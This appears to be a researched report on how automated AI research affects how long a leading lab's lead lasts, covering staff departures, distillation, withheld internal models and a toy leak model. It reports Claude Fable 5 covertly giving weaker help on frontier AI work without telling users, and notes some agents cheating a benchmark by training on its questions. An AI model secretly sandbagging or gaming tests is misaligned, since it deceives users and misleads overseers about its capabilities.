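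Finally, a lab that is clearly ahead can reveal less to its rivals. Labs currently release their models soon after finishing them because competitors would otherwise take their customers. Shlegeris thinks this could change if a lab's AI systems put it solidly ahead, since it could then keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. Rivals couldn't query the withheld model to distill it, and they might not even learn that a new approach works. He writes that "model releases might be delayed and gossip might dry up". Regulation and demands from employees could make labs disclose more. California already requires labs to report every three months on risks from models they use internally.

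Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, also said on the 20VC podcast that he expected the leading labs to pull further ahead. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* dates the interview to early April 2026. He added that more computing power still brought substantial returns, so the labs could pull ahead even if secrets kept spreading as before. His prediction covers the leading group's gap over everyone else, not how long any one lab stays in front.

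### How much of the research AI does

According to Ball, lab staff were already saying that AI wrote most or all of their code. That alone doesn't show how much AI speeds up research, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included.

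Anthropic says in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the company has already passed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

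A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works it out roughly as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so the lab needs four to nine times as much labour.
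3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster, which pushes the requirement up to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This agrees with Cotra's figure, which is encouraging, but she calls her estimate very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Automation has not yet reduced the number of people who could leave. Cotra assumes the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. Labs still compete hard for people, as Google's staff losses in June 2026 showed. Ball mentions pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

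If AI currently multiplies what a good researcher can do, the first stage of automation could make each departure more damaging to the lab. Cotra compares AI's effect on productivity to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Someone who can direct that much work is more valuable to a rival than before, and probably knows more about the lab's plans than an engineer who used to write one part of the code. The argument that the leak will end applies to a later stage, when AI systems can do the research without most of these people.

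Full automation of AI research may not be far off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation sooner than he used to, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress.

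A less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that it may simply have reached large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, which leaves some room for this explanation. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic had a reasoning model within months of o1 but needed much longer to get the full benefit, even with former OpenAI researchers on its staff.

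### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigned to what came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

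Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these losses on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They were measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase, and he acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

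Private advances may be piling up inside OpenAI, which published the losses but not the methods behind them. A rival that gets those methods late now falls much further behind. A three-month delay put a rival 0.0055 behind in loss at the old pace and puts it 0.039 behind at the new one. Leaks would have to become seven times faster to keep the gap the same size. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's view that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

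But the steep fall may reflect OpenAI's slow years more than automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used compute it couldn't use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, much of the sevenfold figure is a one-off recovery.

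Anthropic's figures allow a partial check. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the Chinese outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two labs' numbers aren't directly comparable, but each lab's pace can be compared with its own past. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.237 for the models Anthropic has announced, a pace of 0.022 a year, which is hardly any faster. Counting an unreleased model at 0.225, the pace was 0.043 a year, about twice as fast as before.

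So Anthropic, the lab with the best evidence of automation, had nothing like a sevenfold acceleration in loss. That fits gw's explanation, but it would also fit if OpenAI had found something in early 2026 that Anthropic didn't have. Testing both labs' models on the same text would help, though even a clear gap wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

Anthropic's progress doesn't seem to come mainly from larger training runs, either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, took over three times that. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research, since experiments, synthetic data and later training all use it. Still, Anthropic reached the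 top with smaller training runs than xAI, which never got there, and this is good evidence that private know-how matters.

Some of that know-how is probably about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods improved it 3.7-fold. The results may differ for larger private models. A departing researcher would have much more trouble taking a huge collection of carefully filtered data than a design trick.

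Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that a change in how its models split text into pieces may have affected the early scores.

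### Models that stay inside the lab

Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released by early December. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, they compare with its strongest released models as follows:

| Month in 2026 | Internal model | Released model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 |

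A released model passed August's internal score within about a month, but none had matched September's by November. Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points between June and November, so a gap of 6.9 points equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, whose loss of 0.732 puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by about two months of progress at OpenAI's new pace, or 16 months at the old one.

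This is the pattern Shlegeris predicted, but three models are a small sample, and a lab may hold a model back because it is still testing it. Anthropic can also use these models in its own research before rivals can study or distill them. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do, so even a released model may be worth more inside the lab than outside it.

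Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows which has the better internal model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, about ten points below Anthropic's November model, but Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Anthropic's real lead could be larger than the public one, or OpenAI could be ahead.

Google has so far released models faster instead of withholding them. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, attributes the faster launch schedule to AI's help in building its successors. While several labs are close together, a company that finishes models sooner has good reason to sell them sooner, and withholding them becomes attractive only once it is sure of its lead.

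Outside evaluators can see some of what the labs withhold. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk study, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But rivals learn little from this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Labs can evidently keep a good deal private, but they sometimes choose not to. A month after that assessment, Anthropic published its loss curve anyway because it wanted to influence how labs agree to slow down.

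### What researchers would lose

Staff can influence a lab because it needs them. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned within days. Staff used their power then to help a chief executive against his board, but they could also use it to object to an unsafe release or a military contract. Researchers can also take their skills elsewhere, as a group from OpenAI did when they founded Anthropic.

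Automation weakens this power only if AI systems can replace researchers. Take Cotra's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of labour, and suppose that 30% of a lab's researchers walk out. The damage depends on what AI does for the ones who stay:

| | Labour lost | Research slows by |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 16% |
| AI makes each researcher 12 times as productive | 30% | 16% |
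| AI works alone and does 11/12 of the research | 2.5% | 1.3% |

In the second case, the researchers have as much power as they had before AI, and may have more because the lab now loses more progress with each month of delay. In the third, management could ignore them. The 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff doesn't show which of these two cases applies, but the labs' rapid hiring suggests they are still much closer to the second.

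The shift to automated research could come quickly. A lab that could do without most of its researchers could also stop telling them about its most important work. They would then have fewer secrets to take to a rival, but they would also be less likely to notice a danger.

Andy Konwinski, whose Laude Institute organised a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco at the end of June, said there that the frontier would close through "a series of decisions" by people in the room. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, describes widespread concern at the meeting that a few closed labs were gathering too much talent, compute and data. If Todd's extrapolation is right, researchers have about a year left to influence those decisions by threatening to leave.

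## The view that the leak would continue without human researchers

A lab that handed most of its research to AI systems would still employ some people, sell to customers and compete with other labs. On this view, its secrets would keep getting out through all three. Its rivals would have AI systems too, so they could do more with whatever they learned.

### Fewer people who each know more

Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers automates so much of its work that it needs only 20 people to direct it. Those 20 would have to know what is working across the whole lab to choose experiments and divide up the chips. At the 11% annual departure rate that SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic, the lab would lose about two of them a year, compared with 110 researchers before automation, but each could describe the entire programme. If everyone who left joined a rival, one would arrive about every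 five and a half months. That is close to the length of the longer leads today, though five and a half months of automated research may produce much more progress than the same period does now.

It isn't clear that the last 20 would know so much more than today's staff. If Shlegeris is right that ordinary technical employees already have more than half of the chief executive's inside information, each person who left would know less than twice as much as one who leaves today, while the number of people leaving would fall 50-fold. The argument is stronger for a lab with strict compartments, where most people now see only a small part of the research.

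People with an unusually wide view have already left labs. Jeff Dean had co-led Gemini, and Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, add that he co-founded the research group Google Brain and started Google's programme to design its own AI chips. Harsh Mehta, a less famous engineer, fits the argument better. He built the first version of Anthropic's platform for automated research, initially on his own, according to Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), in *Investing in Mirendil*. He left in December 2025 with a colleague, Behnam Neyshabur, and their new company, Mirendil, is building a similar platform for outside customers. (Bornstein and Aubakirova work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in it.)

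Researchers who leave an automated lab might know what works without knowing how to build it. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball compares such a lab to a car that teaches itself to fly, whose drivers can explain what it did but did not wire it together. That would be a serious handicap today, because so much of the skill is tacit. But a rival with good AI agents could give the agents an outline and let them work out the rest, so a one-sentence hint might become more valuable. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort began with even less than such a hint, though a computer could check the answer.

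### Renting a competitor's research staff

Unlike a human researcher, who works for one lab at a time, an AI model can work for every paying customer at once, and some of those customers may be training competing models.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the accompanying safety document that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the document's examples, which include building pretraining pipelines and designing AI chips. Anthropic's stated reason, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that the model might speed up developers without "commensurate safeguards".

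Researchers called the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 secret sabotage, and Anthropic apologised a day later, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic kept the restriction, but Fable 5 would now openly pass the affected requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic expected the original rule to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which is plausible because so few customers make such requests.

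Even a weaker model would be a great help to a rival. Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally can be written as:

research speed ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Suppose the leader's internal model makes its researchers 12 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimate, and a rival has equally many people and chips. The rival's multipliers below are invented:

| The rival's AI makes its researchers | The leader's research is faster by |
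|---|---|
| 12 times as productive | No difference |
| 8 times | 1.2× |
| 4 times | 1.7× |
| No more productive (no AI) | 3.5× |

A rival whose model is a third as useful as the leader's loses less than half of its relative speed. It could get that much help unless every company with a good model and everyone who publishes open weights refused to provide it. Understanding AI thought Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's, so a blocked customer could use another model.

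Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI made the opposite complaint. Goldman quotes him as saying that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. The worry is fair for universities and small companies, but it matters less for OpenAI and Google, which have strong models of their own.

A lab that relies on another company's AI models to do its research can also lose access to them suddenly. In June, Anthropic pulled access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos model after the US government imposed export controls, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). Later Fable models went on sale, but a lab that had depended on Fable 5 would have lost it just as its work was starting. Anyone who stole the weights of a leading model could run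 it for research themselves, and no supplier could cut them off.

### Finding the same methods again

AI agents may also let rivals rediscover a lab's methods faster. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, describes a benchmark that comes close to testing this. Agents received models that had been through pretraining only and had to carry out the later training themselves. The developers' own teams had already done this with the same models, so their results show how much the agents missed:

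| Who did the later training | Score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| The developers' own teams | 51.1% | 100% |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February, so the agents went from almost nothing to over a third of the gain in five months. Today's models are much stronger than Opus 4.6 and would presumably do better. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the benchmark's questions. Much of later training is also public knowledge, so the benchmark is only weak evidence that agents could find something a lab had kept secret.

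Small labs can find large improvements by themselves. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the training compute, for around $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, which predicted text better than every open model available for comparison. Its efficiency advantage ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold, depending on the text and the model. Magic ran these tests itself, and it couldn't include the pretrained models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which aren't public. Magic may therefore have found something the leading labs lack, or it may have rediscovered methods they have had for some time.

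How much rediscovery shortens a lead depends on how many improvements are left to find. Ball writes Amodei's fourfold yearly efficiency gain as 400%, and gives a very wide range for what automation might do to it:

- With ten times as many researchers, the gain might grow tenfold, to 4,000% a year.
- It might only double, to 800%, or rise by a fifth, to 480%.
- There might be no additional gains to find, in which case AI would find the same ones sooner.

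Ball doesn't apply this to leads, but under the last possibility, the leader would run out of improvements first, and its rivals would catch up by finding the same ones. In the 4,000% case, a leader that kept more agents running than its rivals could extend its lead.

Ball also thought, in early 2026, that models were poor at coming up with new research directions. That view already looks dated, because AI systems have since solved Navier–Stokes. If it were still true, rivals running similar models on similar problems would tend to find the same small gains, and the secrets worth keeping would come from people, who can leave.

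### Mirendil and the one-person training team

AI labour should make it easier to start a spin-off lab, because the founders no longer need to persuade a hundred colleagues to come with them. Mirendil launched in June 2026 with $200 million and about 20 researchers and engineers from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In November it raised another $1 billion from investors including Google (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal put its valuation at $5 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

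In October, Mirendil announced that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months. The computing cost less than $10 million, including the agents, data processing and preliminary experiments. The project started without existing training code, and the agents wrote more than 99% of the code it needed. They also ran the experiments and diagnosed failures, while the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust.

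The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) says a model the size of Mirendil-Base, between 100 billion and 500 billion weights, normally takes at least dozens of people and often hundreds. It adds that Mirendil used only public data and no distillation. 杨's *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (2026) reports that Mirendil-Base predicted code better, on average across seven outside collections, than every rival in the comparison except Kimi K3. One of the models it beat was Inkling, from Thinking Machines, which had raised $2 billion.

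That comparison favours Mirendil-Base, which specialises in code, while Inkling is a general model. Mirendil also ran the test itself, and a model that predicts code well may still be bad at fixing software. Still, one person with agents did a job that used to need a department. That person probably brought a lot of experience from an earlier employer, so the agents replaced colleagues more than expertise.

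凤凰网 concludes that the barrier to entry has hardly come down, and the cost of compute supports this. Magic's figures imply a price of roughly $2.5 million per 10²⁴ operations. At that price, larger training runs would cost:

| Training run | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Epoch's speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $170 million |
| McCandlish's upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | $250 million |
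| Grok 3 (Epoch's estimate) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | $900 million |

Experiments add to the cost of the final training run. If they cost more than the run itself, as they do at MiniMax and Zhipu, a $250 million run means a programme of over $500 million. Mirendil has raised $1.2 billion in total, enough for perhaps two such programmes. Thinking Machines' cloud deal with Google alone is reportedly worth "single-digit billions" (SiliconANGLE, *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines*, 2026).

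Wages are a small part of such a budget. A hundred researchers at $1 million a year cost about $29 million over three and a half months. Replacing them with agents would save about three-quarters of the cost of a project that needs $10 million of computing, but only about 5% if it needs $500 million. AI labour would therefore make modest models far cheaper but frontier models only slightly cheaper. Mirendil takes a similar view, according to 杨: specialist staff used to be the bottleneck, but from now on it will be compute, data and researchers' judgement.

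Mirendil also has to rent that compute from a competitor's parent company. Google announced in August that Mirendil would use its cloud (Mowry 2026, *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications*), and Google is now also a shareholder in Mirendil.

Mirendil may shorten leads more as a supplier than as a competitor. Its platform, Lor, can run hundreds of agents for days and also works with other developers' models. Bornstein and Aubakirova point out that most big labs have built something similar but have little reason to sell it to competitors. If Lor works well, any company with enough chips could buy a version of what Mehta once built inside Anthropic.

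### Which public channels would survive

If the leader stopped selling its best model, rivals would have only its older models to work with, so distillation and rented labour would both become less useful to them. Some developers object to distillation anyway. Microsoft AI (2026) wrote in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", arguing that imitation is faster but makes a model harder to steer.

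Published research and data would remain valuable. If the gains that Patel and Han measured from public data and public methods multiply, they come to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, compared with the threefold a year that RAND cites for algorithms. At those rates, a lab that learned only from public sources would fall steadily behind, but it would still get more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Public sources would offer less, though, if more labs stopped publishing.

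Rivals would also have their own ideas. Epoch AI notes that, of the catch-up methods it considers, only original research could take a lab past the frontier. Labs with little compute have more reason to gamble on unusual designs, because they lose less than OpenAI would if a run fails. But the labs with the most compute produced most of the big advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, and Epoch expects that to continue.

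### Whether a lab can afford to keep its best model

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it judged the model too good at hacking. Two months later, just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, it released Fable 5, which is Mythos with safety filters. Anthropic said the filters were now good enough. That may fully explain the release, but a company about to seek new shareholders also has an obvious reason to sell its best product.

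Lost sales would slow research more at an automated lab than at a lab today. Suppose withholding a model costs a lab 20% of its revenue, and it cuts research compute by the same share. If people do the research and keep their jobs, research slows by about 11% under Cotra's formula. If AI systems do it, the lab loses a fifth of its staff as well as a fifth of its experiments, and research slows by the full 20%.

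A lab that is far enough ahead can avoid most of that loss by selling its second-best model. On Anthropic's own index, Fable 5.2 is three points above GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic could withhold its stronger November model and still have the highest-scoring product on the market. If OpenAI released something better than Fable 5.2, Anthropic would have to choose between keeping the November model secret and keeping its customers. How much a lab can cheaply withhold therefore depends on how good its rivals' public models are.

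Anthropic doesn't seem to think its lead is secure enough for it to make bigger sacrifices. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company said it would not pause development alone, because the "least cautious" developers might catch up.

### Forecasts of wider and narrower gaps

Epoch AI thinks automated research could widen the gap between labs with a lot of compute and labs with little, even if the compute gap stays the same. Under Cotra's formula, a lab with ten times the compute of a rival does research about 3.2 times as fast if their human teams are the same size. Once AI systems supply the labour, the extra compute also runs ten times as many researchers, and the lab does research ten times as fast.

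This would separate the rich labs from the poor ones, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could stay close together. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* makes a stronger forecast, that the lab with the best feedback loop between AI and research will win. The company also co-authored the timelines forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Early in 2026 it picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year, despite ranking it last of five labs in both compute and data. Anthropic topped the ECI in November, but FutureSearch had also ranked it first for talent, so the correct pick doesn't show that automation put Anthropic ahead.

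Forecasts of narrower gaps are vaguer. The Next Web suggests that if AI can automate its own research, advantages such as thousands of staff and years of accumulated knowledge will "look less permanent". This claim is probably right about staff, but it leaves out compute. Even Mirendil's investors don't predict that the company will overtake the big labs. Bornstein and Aubakirova say the labs' advantage is compounding, and they expect outsiders to push the frontier in their own fields, such as materials science and drug discovery.

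Most of the case for a continuing leak still rests on forecasts:

| Route | Observed by December 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining staff | The engineer who first built Anthropic's research platform left and co-founded a company to sell one | A lab's last few researchers each know most of its programme |
| Rented labour | Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development | Rivals use rented models to find a leader's private methods |
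| Rediscovery | Agents achieved about a third of what developers' own teams did in later training | Agents rediscover secrets as fast as the leader finds new ones |
| Small spin-offs | One researcher and AI agents trained a good code-prediction model for under $10 million | A lab like that reaches the general frontier |
| Withheld models | Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models than they sell | A leader keeps its best model to itself for long enough to cut off distillation |
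| Gaps between labs | Anthropic reached first place while using AI heavily in its research | Automated research makes the gaps much wider, or much narrower |

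## How leaks and faster research combine to set the length of a lead

Automation could stop some leaks, speed up others, and speed up research. The net effect on a lead depends partly on whether the lead is measured in ideas or in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, at first confused the two measures.

### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses a toy model to argue that a single AI project could dominate without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which others had thought it would need to do. Each project in the model makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and everything that anyone has published. The project with the biggest hoard therefore knows the most, even if all the others together discover far more.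 It pulls further ahead as long as it hoards new ideas faster than the runner-up does.

Kokotajlo assumed for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At 10 times the pace, a three-year lead should then be enough, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months.

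Kokotajlo argued that a project could stay ahead for that long because leaks and spying would become only slightly faster, since they would still depend on people in companies and governments much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that some project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, though he wasn't very confident about the leaks.

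(One of his numbers is off. He wrote that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the pace it is 5 to 50 years. The low end is far short of the 30 years he needed.)

### The mistake about time

Kokotajlo identified a bigger problem himself in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

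He compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets 90% from public sources, the public ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the time gap becomes much shorter.

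This led Kokotajlo to withdraw his argument. He now thought that keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in past accelerations, because leaks would speed up less than the technology.

A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on a lab's lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". A lab needs a lead in time if it wants to stop and test a model, and a lead in ideas if it wants to defeat everyone else's cyber defences.

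### A simple model of the gap

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are invented. The leading lab gains *r* ideas a month. It withholds a share *s* of them (the private share), and the follower gets the rest immediately. Each month, a fraction *k* of the withheld ideas that the follower still lacks reaches it by some route (the leak rate). If the follower lacks *G* ideas, then:

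change in *G* per month = *s* × *r* − *k* × *G*

A wider gap leaks more ideas each month, so the gap stops growing once the leaks equal the newly withheld ideas:

*G* = *s* × *r* / *k*

Dividing by *r* gives the lead in months of the leader's current work:

lead = *s* / *k*

Suppose the leader gains ten ideas a month and withholds 30% of them, and a twelfth of all the ideas still secret leak each month. The gap settles at 36 ideas, because at that point three ideas leak each month and the leader withholds three new ones. The leader takes 3.6 months to produce 36 ideas.

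Economists have long used equations like this. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, used one for firms and farmers who close a fixed fraction of the gap between their technology and the best available. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar equation to two countries developing AI. The country that is behind closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which is near the 8.3% assumed here. But Gan chose that rate to fit other people's judgements about the lead, so it is not independent evidence for the rate assumed here.

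Measuring a lead gives only the ratio of *s* to *k*. A lead of 3.6 months would also fit a lab that withholds 60% of its ideas and leaks a sixth of the stock each month, or one that withholds 10% and leaks a thirty-sixth.

### All research becomes ten times faster

Now suppose that every lab's research speeds up tenfold, while *s* and *k* stay the same. The leader gains 100 ideas a month, so its 36 secret ideas are suddenly worth only 0.36 months, or 11 days. This is the drop that Kokotajlo had overlooked. But the leader also withholds 30 new ideas a month, and at first only three leak, so the gap grows again:

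| Time since the speed-up | Gap in ideas | Lead in months | Same gap in months of old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 36 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Immediately after | 36 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 128 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 1 year | 241 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 2 years | 316 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Eventually | 360 | 3.6 | 36 |

The lead is as long as before, but each month of it brings as much research progress as ten months did previously. So Kokotajlo's original conclusion can still hold despite his correction if the fast period lasts long enough.

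The lead may not fully recover during such a speed-up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a 40% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into four months, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would fit into one. Both are speed-ups of roughly tenfold. The lead in this example would have recovered to only 1.3 months after the four-month period, or 2.4 months after the one-year period.

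The lead also recovers more slowly when the leak rate is lower. Three labs that start with the same lead would regain half of what they lost in about four months with a leak rate of a sixth, eight months with a twelfth, and two years with a thirty-sixth. A lab whose lead depends on a few well-kept secrets would therefore have a short lead for most of a fast period.

### How much of the leak runs through people

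So far *k* has stayed fixed, but it combines routes that automation could push in opposite directions. Suppose that departures and talk make up half of it, and that rediscovery and distillation make up the other half. With research ten times as fast, the lead eventually settles at one of these values (months of old-pace progress are in brackets):

| | Rediscovery and distillation stay as slow as before | Rediscovery and distillation speed up tenfold |
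|---|---|---|
| People still leak | 3.6 months (36) | 0.65 months (6.5) |
| People no longer leak | 7.2 months (72) | 0.72 months (7.2) |

If people stop leaking and nothing else about the leak changes, the lead doubles to 7.2 months. If people stop leaking but the other routes speed up with research, the lead is only 0.72 months, or about 22 days, just two days longer than if people kept leaking. The 60-day wait that Amodei proposes is nearly three times as long as that 22-day lead.

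Yet the 22-day lead represents twice as much progress as the original 3.6-month lead, because the follower now lacks 72 ideas instead of 36. Forecasters could correctly say that automation had shortened the lead or lengthened it, depending on whether they measured it in time or in ideas.

The result for other splits follows from one formula. If people account for a share *p* of the leak and stop leaking, and the other routes become *x* times as fast, then:

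new lead = old lead / ((1 − *p*) × *x*)

| Share of the leak through people | Other routes unchanged | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Lead gets shorter if other routes speed up by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.45 months | 1.25× |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 2.4 months | 0.72 months | 2× |
| 90% | 36 months | 12 months | 3.6 months | 10× |

This is the main source of disagreement about automation. If departing researchers explain most of today's short leads, leads should become much longer once AI does the research, but if rivals mostly rediscover or distill what they need, a lead should last weeks. Nobody has measured either *p* or *x*.

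Kokotajlo's argument that leaks won't speed up is convincing for gossip and job changes, which depend on people. It is less convincing for rediscovery, which is itself research. If a rival's AI systems did other work ten times faster, they would probably rediscover the leader's secrets faster too.

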